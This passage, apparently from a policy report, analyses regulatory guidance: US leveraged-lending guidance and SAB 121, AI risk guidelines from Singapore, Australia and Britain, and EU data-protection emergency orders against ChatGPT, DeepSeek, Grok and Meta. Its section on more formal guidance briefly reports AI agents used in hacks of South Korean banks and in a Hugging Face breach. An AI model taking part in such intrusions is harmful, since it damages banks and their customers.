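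The guidance was only one cause of the growth of private credit. White & Case also points to low interest rates, the growth of private equity, and borrowers' preference for dealing with one lender. Capital rules also encouraged that growth. A bank generally has to count the full amount of a company loan when it calculates its capital requirement, but may count as little as 20% of a suitably structured loan to a private credit fund. At the basic 8% minimum, lending $100 million directly requires $8 million of capital, while lending it through a fund can require as little as $1.6 million. This incentive would have existed without the guidance, so the studies are better evidence that the guidance changed large banks' behavior than that it created the private credit industry.

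### The 2017 opinion and the 2025 rescission

In March 2017 Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked GAO whether the lending guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The three agencies argued that it was a general statement of policy, which was not binding and settled no issues. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), GAO accepted that description but concluded that the guidance was still a rule, because the Act's definition covers agency statements of future policy. GAO reached the same conclusion about the model-risk letter two years later.

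Toomey's request also covered a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on discrimination in car loans, as American Banker's *GAO ruling puts leveraged lending guidance in GOP crosshairs* reported. GAO found that the bulletin was a rule too, and in May 2018 Congress and President Trump cancelled it, the first time anyone had used the Act against guidance. Congress never held a vote on cancelling the lending guidance, which stayed in place for eight more years.

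The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025. They said in a joint statement (OCC 2025) that it had pushed lending out of regulated banks and caught loans it was never meant to cover, including some to financially strong companies. They also said the agencies had never submitted it to Congress, although GAO had found that they should. Examiners had used the guidance despite that omission, but the omission gave new leadership a convenient reason to withdraw it.

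The two agencies published eight general principles as a replacement. The agencies kept the idea that a borrower should be able to reduce its debt over a reasonable period, but removed the numbers and told each bank to write its own definition of a leveraged loan. Examiners still review how banks make these loans, rate their risk and set aside reserves for losses, according to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025).

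The Fed did not join the OCC and FDIC in withdrawing the leveraged lending guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), the letter that sent the guidance to the Fed's banks, was still on its website in July 2026 with no notice of rescission, and the Fed does not appear to have withdrawn it since. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Fed's version has any legal effect, and White & Case doubts that Fed examiners now treat it as binding. Even so, two banks making the same loan can face different published expectations depending on who supervises them.

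Withdrawing the guidance may not bring the lending back to banks. Banking Dive quoted a JPMorgan analyst who expected business lending to speed up, "potentially sharply at some banks". But White & Case thinks the move to private lenders, which the guidance encouraged, is now deeply entrenched and also has other causes.

### Staff Accounting Bulletin 121

The SEC's accounting staff published Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 on 31 March 2022. Such bulletins give the staff's view of how companies should apply accounting standards, and the commissioners do not vote on them. Listed companies rarely disregard the bulletins, because the staff may then object to their accounts, which can hold up a share offering.

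When a bank looks after a client's shares, the shares belong to the client and stay off the bank's balance sheet. For crypto-assets, the SEC staff wanted a company that safeguarded them for users to record a liability equal to their market value, along with a matching asset. The staff were concerned that thieves could steal the assets or the company could lose the keys that control them, that regulation was patchy, and that it was unclear who would own the assets if the company went bankrupt. The question of ownership soon arose when the crypto lender Celsius went bankrupt in July 2022. A judge later ruled that coins in its interest-bearing accounts belonged to the company, not its customers.

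The bulletin's main effect on crypto exchanges was to make their balance sheets much larger. At the end of 2022, customers' crypto made up about $75 billion of the roughly $90 billion in assets reported by the exchange Coinbase. The bulletin was more expensive for banks, because their capital requirements depend on their assets. A bank holding $1 billion of customers' bitcoin would need at least $80 million of capital if its regulator treated the new asset like an ordinary loan, though the service earns only small fees. In February 2024, bank trade groups complained that the bulletin had kept banks from holding the coins of the new bitcoin investment funds.

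Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had asked GAO about the bulletin. GAO concluded on 31 October 2023 that it was a rule, even though it came from staff, and that the SEC should have submitted it. The House voted 228 to 182 to disapprove it on 8 May 2024, and the Senate did the same on 16 May, 60 to 38. President Biden vetoed the resolution on 31 May. He objected that it would limit the SEC's ability to deal with future problems, a reference to the ban on reissuing a similar rule. The House tried to override the veto in July, but the vote of 228 to 184 fell short of two-thirds.

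The bulletin stayed in effect, but the SEC's staff applied it less strictly. In September 2024 the SEC's chief accountant described arrangements in which the staff had not objected to a company leaving the liability off its balance sheet, including one where a bank had protected customers' assets from its own bankruptcy. The SEC rescinded the bulletin on 23 January 2025, three days after the change of administration. Companies now follow the ordinary accounting standard for possible losses and record a liability only if a loss is probable and they can estimate it.

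Six months later, Congress passed a law that rejected the staff's approach. The GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value) that President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, bars the SEC and the bank regulators from requiring banks, credit unions and trust companies to count customers' digital assets as their own liabilities. It also bars extra capital requirements for holding those assets, except to cover operational risks such as theft. Before the Act, a future SEC could have reversed the rescission with another bulletin, but for the institutions the Act covers, Congress would now have to change the law. No statute protects the withdrawal of the lending guidance, so new leaders at the OCC and the FDIC could restore it.

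### What the 2021 rule forbids examiners to do

In September 2018, eleven months after GAO's opinion on leveraged lending, the bank regulators limited how examiners could use guidance. They issued a joint statement that guidance does not have the force of law. The LSTA, the trade group for the loan market, relayed the law firm Davis Polk's view that there was no longer such a thing as a "violation" of guidance and that the agencies probably could not use bright-line tests such as the six-times ratio.

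But the statement was itself guidance, so it did not bind the agencies. Two bank trade groups petitioned them to turn it into a binding rule, and in 2021 the three bank regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the credit union regulator each did. All five rules ban criticising or penalising a bank for a "violation" of guidance. The agencies also intend to limit numerical thresholds in guidance, and to make clear that any they use are only examples.

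Under the rule, an examiner could not criticize a bank simply for lending at 6.5 times EBITDA. The examiner could still object that the bank had no credible forecast of repayment and cite the guidance as an example of what a sound forecast includes.

The trade groups had also asked the agencies to confine matters requiring attention to breaches of law and unsafe practices. The agencies refused in 2021 because they wanted examiners to be able to address weak practices before they became that serious. The OCC and the FDIC accepted much of the trade groups' position in the rule that took effect in November 2026.

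### Speed against consultation

Agencies defend guidance as quick to issue and easy to revise. SAB 121 supports the claim about speed, since companies had to apply it to accounts for periods ending after 15 June 2022, eleven weeks after the staff published it. The lending guidance supports neither claim well, because the agencies took almost a year to finalise their proposal and made no changes after 2014 until two of them rescinded the guidance.

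Banks object that agencies use guidance to make rules without consulting the people who must follow them. This objection is stronger for the 2014 questions and answers than for the 2013 guidance. The agencies took comments on the 2013 guidance, and most of the letters were supportive. They published the 2014 questions and answers without consultation, and judging by both studies, it was these that changed banks' lending. The SEC staff did not consult on SAB 121 either. If they had, bank regulators and custodians would probably have pointed out its effect on capital.

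The SEC staff could have issued the bulletin at once and taken comments afterwards, as agencies do with interim final rules. This would have been just as fast and might have produced an exception for well-protected bank custody in 2022, two years before the staff began allowing exceptions case by case. For leveraged lending, the OCC and the FDIC have promised to put any further guidance through notice and comment, which is slower, but they published eight principles that same day without doing so.

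## AI guidance for financial firms in Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom

Singapore's financial regulator took eight years to get from general principles on AI to detailed guidelines, and it worked with banks and insurers for much of that time. Other regulators had to act far more quickly in 2026, when Claude Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, proved able to find software flaws at scale. Financial supervisors feared that attackers would use such models against banks. In April and May, regulators in Australia and Britain published warnings to firms, and Hong Kong's regulator announced new measures. These regulators relied on their existing powers over financial firms, without using a statute on AI.

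### From principles to guidelines in Singapore

On 12 November 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published fourteen principles for firms that use AI and data analytics. The principles are grouped under fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018), they were probably the first such guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator.

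The principles are brief. Some of them appear in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to finance. For example, firms should regularly review their data and models for accuracy and unintended bias, and should hold decisions made with AI to at least the ethical standards they apply to human decisions. These principles do not explain how a bank should test a credit model for bias.

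MAS therefore set up Veritas, a consortium of financial institutions, consultancies and technology companies that produced methods and software for applying the principles between 2020 and 2023, according to the law firm Linklaters. FinRegLab's *Veritas Industry Consortium Assessment Methodologies for Responsible Use of AI* (2022) lists five white papers, a checklist and an open-source toolkit that MAS released in February 2022 after working with 27 institutions. The papers gave firms a way to measure their ethical practices in numbers, instead of relying on qualitative checks as before, and a way to decide how much to explain about a model's predictions. The toolkit could calculate fairness metrics automatically and connect to a firm's own systems, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*.

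MAS launched a second industry project, MindForge, on generative AI in mid-2023 (MAS press release, Mondo Visione), and the project published a white paper on the technology's risks for banks in May 2024. MAS also reviewed how key banks were using AI in 2024. It drew on that review for draft guidelines, which it opened for comment from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) summarises the draft). Under the draft, each firm would keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it. Firms would then match controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight to the rating.

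The MindForge consortium wrote handbooks to accompany the draft. One, for executives, sets out seventeen considerations. A longer one explains how to put them into practice, and MAS published it with case studies on 20 March 2026, half a year before it settled the text that the handbook was meant to support. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* counts 24 firms in the consortium, including banks, insurers and capital markets firms. Having firms write the handbook made the advice more likely to work in practice, but it also created a risk that the handbook would describe what the consortium's members already did, which would require little of them and possibly too much of smaller firms. To address the burden on smaller firms, the consortium said that a firm should scale its controls to its business and its use of AI.

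MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. American bank regulators had left both out of their model-risk guidance six months earlier. Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reports that respondents strongly supported a principles-based approach that adjusts to risk.

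MAS gave firms more time than it had proposed. The draft allowed twelve months to meet all the expectations. Under the final version, firms should meet those on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle and on staff and technical capability from 7 October 2028.

### One requirement over eight years

The 2018 principles had one sentence on models from outside vendors, which made firms "accountable for both internally developed and externally sourced" models. If an insurer rented a program from a software company to decide which claims needed a closer look, and the program treated some customers unfairly, the insurer could not shift the blame to the vendor. But the sentence did not explain how to check a program whose code the vendor kept secret.

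Veritas helped with part of that problem. Many fairness metrics need only a program's decisions and some facts about the customers, so the insurer could calculate them without seeing the code. The results would have shown whether the program flagged one group's claims more often than another's, but not why.

In the 2025 draft, MAS repeated that a firm remains responsible for the risks when it uses an outside provider. It added that its existing outsourcing requirements also apply to AI, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. Two of the seventeen considerations in the MindForge handbook then set out tasks for applying this. The insurer should improve how it buys AI, assesses vendors and writes contracts across the whole business. Before using the claims program, it should also assess the extra risks that AI brings.

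The final guidelines hold firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, regardless of who developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). In the draft, MAS had listed third-party AI among many life-cycle controls, but by October it was one of four key expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

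The basic requirement hardly changed between 2018 and 2026, though over that period firms received methods for meeting it and eventually a deadline. If the final text keeps the draft's structure, firms will not have to meet the detailed controls on third-party AI until October 2028, almost ten years after MAS first stated the principle.

### What a guideline can do in Singapore

MAS sorts its instruments by legal effect in a list that the compliance website AML-CFT reproduces. A notice binds a class of firms, and a directive usually binds a single firm. MAS can make breaching either a criminal offence. Guidelines describe principles or best practice. Departing from them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS may consider a firm's record of following them when it assesses the firm's risk.

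MAS can act on that assessment. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which deals with cloud outsourcing, explains that MAS may order a firm to fix the weaknesses MAS finds, change an outsourcing arrangement or bring the work back in-house. If MAS took the same approach to AI, the insurer that rents its claims program could not be fined for failing to assess the vendor, but it could have to stop using the program, which might cost it more than a fine.

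MAS can openly count poor observance of its guidelines against a firm, which American bank regulators have barred themselves from doing with their own guidance. MAS guidelines therefore probably carry more weight, although neither kind creates a legal duty. MAS could also issue a binding notice on AI without new legislation, as it has already done for technology risk alongside its guidelines.

The 2018 principles remain in place because MAS intended the new guidelines to complement them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. This is only weak evidence of entrenchment, since MAS kept adding to the principles as the technology changed, whereas the American model-risk letter went fifteen years without revision. The principles have not led to codification either, because their content has moved into more detailed guidelines rather than a statute or binding rule. No firm appears to have challenged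 the principles in court.

The guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult firms again in 2027 on what further guidance they need. In November 2026 its head, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, because safeguards were still too weak. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol that a bank could use to check an agent's identity and authority.

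### Australia's letters on AI

Supervisors across Asia and the Pacific reacted to Claude Mythos in April 2026. South Korea's Financial Services Commission reportedly held an emergency meeting with the security chiefs of banks and insurers (iTnews, *ASIC, APRA among regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos*). MAS responded just as quickly, telling firms to find and close their vulnerabilities faster. In July it formed a taskforce on the cyber threat with Singapore's banking association.

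The most detailed response came from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and most superannuation (pension) funds. It wrote to all of them on 30 April, partly because of Mythos and partly to report on its late-2025 examination of how a sample of large firms used AI. APRA (2026) found that all the firms were adopting AI but their controls lagged behind. Many boards could not properly question management about AI and relied too much on vendors' presentations. Some firms depended on a single provider for several uses, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. Systems for managing who can log in to what had not adjusted to AI agents.

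APRA set out what it expected in four areas:

- **Security.** Firms should patch software promptly, test code that AI has written and control what agents can do. Where AI supports a critical operation, they need a credible fallback.
- **Governance.** Each firm should keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses, assign an owner for each stage of a system's life and involve people in high-risk decisions.
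- **Suppliers.** Firms should map the whole supply chain, including their suppliers' own suppliers, and obtain contracts that let them see how a model behaves and when it changes.
- **Assurance.** Occasional checks on samples do not suit models whose behaviour shifts over time, so firms should monitor important systems continuously. Their auditors need the skills to assess AI independently.

Whether the letter added any duty is disputed. When it published the letter, APRA said that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". It presented the expectations as applications of its prudential standards, which are binding rules, and threatened firms that manage AI badly with stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement. But Clayton Utz lawyers Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the expectations go "materially beyond"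 the wording of the standards on risk management, operational risk and information security.

Corrs' *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* points out that CPS 234, the information security standard, requires a firm's defences to match the size and extent of the threats it faces. If AI makes attacks faster, defences that were adequate last year may no longer comply, even though the rule hasn't changed. In its letter, APRA told firms it thinks this has happened. CPS 230, the operational risk standard, already has requirements on important suppliers and tested exit arrangements, so a bank that could not replace a critical AI provider may be in breach.

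Requirements for an inventory of AI uses or a minimum level of AI knowledge on the board are harder to find in those two standards. Corrs connects board knowledge to APRA's governance standard and to a law on the accountability of individual executives, but both are written in general terms. Clayton Utz's argument is stronger here, because APRA would have trouble penalising a firm only for having no inventory, and would probably need to show that the firm had failed to manage a risk as a result.

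### What the Australian regulators did next

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and financial services, sent its own letter on 8 May. Commissioner Simone Constant wrote that "the clock is at a minute to midnight" and described cyber resilience as a core obligation of holding a licence. ASIC also told firms to put the letter before their boards and risk committees, which meant each firm would have a record of when its directors learned of the risk.

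Such a record could matter in court. Australian directors must act with reasonable care and diligence, and in a 2026 case brought by ASIC, the Federal Court observed that this duty covers overseeing non-financial risks. A director who had read the letter and done nothing would find it harder to claim the danger was unforeseeable. Corrs advises boards to be ready to show, in enforcement proceedings if necessary, that they acted before an incident.

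In June and July APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations, including some suppliers they do not regulate. On 27 August they published their conclusions in *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026). The paper covers accidents as well as attacks, since an autonomous agent can do damage that nobody intended. The regulators told boards to decide before a crisis who may shut a system down, which services to restore first and when to stop relying on a supplier. They added a checklist of preparations for boards and executives, which ASIC (2026) published alongside the paper. On 1 September they released notes from two meetings with the heads of superannuation funds.

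The regulators want firms to share information about threats and map the suppliers they have in common, because a failure at one cloud or AI provider could disrupt many firms at once. But competitors that exchange commercially sensitive information may break competition law. APRA and ASIC could not waive that law, so they told firms to seek an exemption from the competition regulator where necessary.

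APRA has said it will consider whether it needs to take further policy action. Neither APRA nor ASIC appears to have brought a case over the AI expectations themselves, but ASIC cites a court outcome earlier in 2026 against the bond dealer FIIG Securities to show that existing law already requires effective cyber controls.

### Britain's joint statement and Hong Kong's tests

The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly issued the UK's main statement on Mythos-class models on 15 May 2026. The FCA oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. The joint text reduced the risk that a firm supervised by two of these bodies would face conflicting demands.

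The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that the best models already outperformed a skilled practitioner at cyber tasks and worked faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They told firms to make sure that their boards understood the threat and let it guide spending, especially on old systems that vendors no longer support. Firms should be able to sort and fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", using automation where appropriate. They should also know what outside software they depend on, including open-source code, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

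The British authorities' note dealt almost entirely with the AI that attackers use, while APRA also dealt with the AI that firms use. The British authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce any new expectations and that the note brought together existing messages. This was plausible because Britain already has binding rules on operational resilience. Such a footnote also gives the authorities an answer to anyone who complains that they made new demands without consultation.

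But repeating an old expectation in new conditions can change what it requires. A firm that used to fix serious flaws within a month could reasonably have believed that it met the rules. After May 2026 it would find that timetable harder to defend, even though the authorities had told it that nothing was new. The same happens under the Australian standard on information security, except that APRA openly described its letter as a set of expectations and warned of enforcement.

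The British authorities said they would keep monitoring frontier AI and work with firms through an industry group on operational resilience. By October, the Bank of England was pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

Hong Kong's approach relied more on testing. In April the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator and de facto central bank, named Mythos as an example of the evolving threat. It said it would introduce a cyber resilience testing framework, focused on how well banks respond to an attack and recover their data, and form a taskforce with the industry. The announcements themselves created no duty. Whether the tests create one will depend on whether banks must take them and what happens to a bank that does badly. The regulator could learn more from a test than from a letter, since a test shows whether a recovery plan works and not just whether a bank has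 one. It is too early to say whether Hong Kong's tests will show this.

### Towards more formal guidance

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters report of 13 October, drew on six people familiar with the matter. The sources thought that advances in frontier AI might require expensive investment in cyber recovery, closer attention to outside technology providers and, in some jurisdictions, more formal guidance. European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, feared that serious disruption could come sooner than they had expected. In the United States, three regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

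Incidents had added to the pressure. The security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Agents developed by OpenAI had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

So far, "more formal" has meant longer and more specific guidance. Singapore published its guidelines six days before the Reuters report, and the American OCC published its framework for examiners three weeks after it. Neither document is binding. The US government separately imposed binding export controls on the Mythos models themselves.

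Australia and Singapore offer the closest comparison between a fast route and a slow one, because APRA and MAS ask for much the same things: an inventory, informed boards, control over suppliers and continuing checks on models. APRA went from examining firms to publishing its expectations in about six months and set no transition period, while firms in Singapore have until 2027 or 2028. In moving this quickly, APRA did not consult publicly on the text, which partly explains the dispute over whether the letter exceeds the standards. A consultation would have let firms ask which expectations rest on a binding rule and given APRA a reason to answer.

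Regulators could more easily justify acting quickly on cyber defence than on governance. Australia and Britain already had binding rules on resilience, and the threat was immediate, so regulators writing to firms mainly had to explain how the facts had changed. Rules on how a firm should run its own AI were much less developed, so MAS had reason to develop methods with firms first, though it is hard to see why this needed eight years.

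The American guidance on leveraged loans changed large banks' lending only after the agencies clarified it, which suggests that follow-up may matter more than publication date. APRA and ASIC followed their letters with a joint paper and a checklist within four months, and Singapore's firms had handbooks before the final guidelines existed. If firms respond as the American banks did, regulators in both countries are better placed than the American agencies were.

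It is too early to judge whether these documents will shape binding law. Singapore's guidelines are not yet in effect, and the Australian and British documents are about seven months old. No court appears to have considered any of them, and no legislature has put their content into a statute. The clearest sign of influence would be APRA writing its AI expectations into its prudential standards, or MAS turning part of its guidelines into a notice. A serious AI-enabled attack on a bank would probably make either step happen sooner.

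## Emergency orders by European data protection authorities against AI services

The financial regulators in Singapore, Australia and Britain told firms what they expected and mostly left them to act on it themselves. A European data protection authority can go much further. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, it can forbid a company to use people's data from the moment the company receives the order. Since 2023, authorities have used urgent powers against ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the training of X's chatbot Grok on users' posts, and Meta's targeted advertising. In each case they acted before any investigation was finished.

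### Who may act, and for how long

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including training a model on it. The article sets no maximum period. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

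Which authority may use this power depends on where the company is based. Under the "one-stop shop" arrangement, the authority in the EU country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases and consults the others. Ireland leads for X, Meta and, since 2024, OpenAI. If a company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act for the people in its own country.

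In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority other than the lead bypass the one-stop shop's usual consultation and adopt provisional measures if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only on its own territory and last at most three months. The authority must send them, with reasons, to the European Commission, the other authorities concerned and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. For a lasting result, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board should adopt within two weeks by simple majority.

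### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that strangers could also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports of the fault. On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

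The order is short. Garante (2023) gives four grounds, with a sentence or two on each:

- OpenAI told neither its users nor the other people whose data it had collected what it was doing with the data.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

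The Garante concluded that OpenAI was breaching five articles of the GDPR, but did not mention the leak of 20 March. It used Article 58(2)(f) rather than Article 66 because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. Under the Garante's internal rules, the president can sign a measure alone if the matter is too urgent to convene the four-member panel, but the measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it within thirty days. The panel ratified this one on 8 April.

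The Garante's order restricted OpenAI's processing of Italians' data and did not require it to close ChatGPT, but the company could hardly run the service in Italy without that processing. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and promised to cooperate (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, 2023). The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI's responses appear in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

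| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the training to everyone whose data it used, including non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
| Show users the notice before they register or return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Gave Europeans a form for objections and erasure |
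| Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction was impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training; use consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users opt out of training on their own data | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
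| Ask every user's age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Verify ages properly | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Published notices and an interview without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Garante welcomed its return "with enhanced transparency and rights for European users". OpenAI offered the objection form to users across Europe, not only in Italy.

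The conditions left open the hardest legal question, whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. In March the Garante had found that it did not, but in April it let the company choose between consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a company to use people's data without asking, provided that their rights do not outweigh its interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, and the Garante restored the service without ruling on whether that choice was lawful. The Board took up the question in an opinion on AI models in December 2024. The age check was also weak, because a child could enter a false date of birth.

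Soon after the service was restored, OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about the campaign. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer. The Garante objected that it had not approved any of this, and later rejected a revised plan as unlikely to reach enough people. Yoti's proposed checks included estimating a user's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years, a large error for a threshold of 13.

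### The fine and the Rome ruling

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, informed people poorly, not checked ages and failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak. It also penalised OpenAI for not running the campaign and ordered a new six-month one.

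OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. The judge considered only OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

The dispute centred on the Irish authority's recognition of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally accused the company. The Garante accepted that Ireland now had the lead for continuing breaches and sent those files to Dublin. It kept jurisdiction over the breaches it considered complete before that date.

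The judge rejected this division between completed and continuing breaches. A 2019 opinion by the Board states that if a company sets up in Europe during a proceeding, the case passes to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the Board had described the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches. The judge read that word as describing the most common cases, without excluding completed breaches. The judge also reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

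The Tribunale di Roma overturned a €15 million fine using a rule from the Board's opinion, which is not binding. The court itself classed the opinion as soft law and acknowledged that the GDPR does not expressly cover a change of establishment. The EU's top court had required national judges to take banking guidelines into consideration, but the Rome judge gave the Board's opinion nearly the weight of legislation.

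It is unclear who can now punish OpenAI for its conduct in 2022 and 2023. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish authority will take over the case. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes this. It argues that an authority leads because the company has an establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had one there. If so, the ruling took the case from Italy without giving it to another authority, and a company under investigation would have a reason to open an EU office quickly. The argument is serious, and the judge did not answer it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, and it is not publicly clear whether the Garante has appealed.

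The ruling did not address the 2023 emergency order. OpenAI had asked the Garante to lift the order but does not appear to have challenged it in court. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its sanctions case in January 2024, before Ireland took the lead, which suggests that it also had the power to act in March 2023. Ireland now leads on OpenAI, so the Garante could block ChatGPT on its own only under Article 66, for up to three months.

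### What the block cost users and firms

The block was sudden and affected one country, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere, before and after it began. Two studies made this comparison for software developers and got different results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the activity of more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy's block on ChatGPT and the first four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their software. Italian users with newer accounts did more. They were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's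 mistakes had been slowing down less experienced programmers. They also found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks and in use of the Tor network, both of which hide a user's location.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT block to four weeks after it ended. They measured productivity by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. When Italians lost ChatGPT, their productivity fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Discussion and review of other people's code rose by 9.6% when access returned. In this study, novices' productivity depended most on ChatGPT.

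The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a four-week block, because the gains Kreitmeir and Raschky found were already shrinking within days. In both studies, only one country lost access, so anything else that happened to Italian developers that April would look like an effect of the block.

Italy's order against ChatGPT also affected financial firms. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italian analysts used less AI-generated text and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that investors were less well informed.

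*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier paper by the same team (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reported a much larger effect. During the block, Italian companies whose work was most exposed to generative AI lost around 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones, after comparison with similar European firms. The value of the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Four weeks without one chatbot can hardly have cost those companies 9% of their future profits, since people could get around the block or use rival products. The researchers saw no rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors may have been worried about further regulation. That explanation is more plausible, and it implies that an emergency order can cost firms more by making investors expect further regulation than by restricting a service.

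None of these studies measured what Italians gained in privacy, so they cannot show whether the block was worth its cost.

### DeepSeek, Grok and Meta

The other three cases used different legal routes, and the results depended heavily on whether the company wanted to stay in Europe.

| Measure | Legal route | What changed at the company | How long it lasted | Court test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | Article 58(2)(f) | New notices, opt-outs and age questions | Four weeks | None of the order itself; the later fine annulled |
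| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | Article 58(2)(f) | No known change to its data practices | Still in force in March 2026 | None known |
| Ireland, Grok, August 2024 | Application to the High Court | X stopped using a set of European posts | About four weeks in court; the undertaking is permanent | Settled before a ruling |
| Norway, Meta, July 2023 | Article 66 | Meta moved to asking for consent or payment | Three months, then a permanent ban across Europe | Oslo court refused to suspend it |

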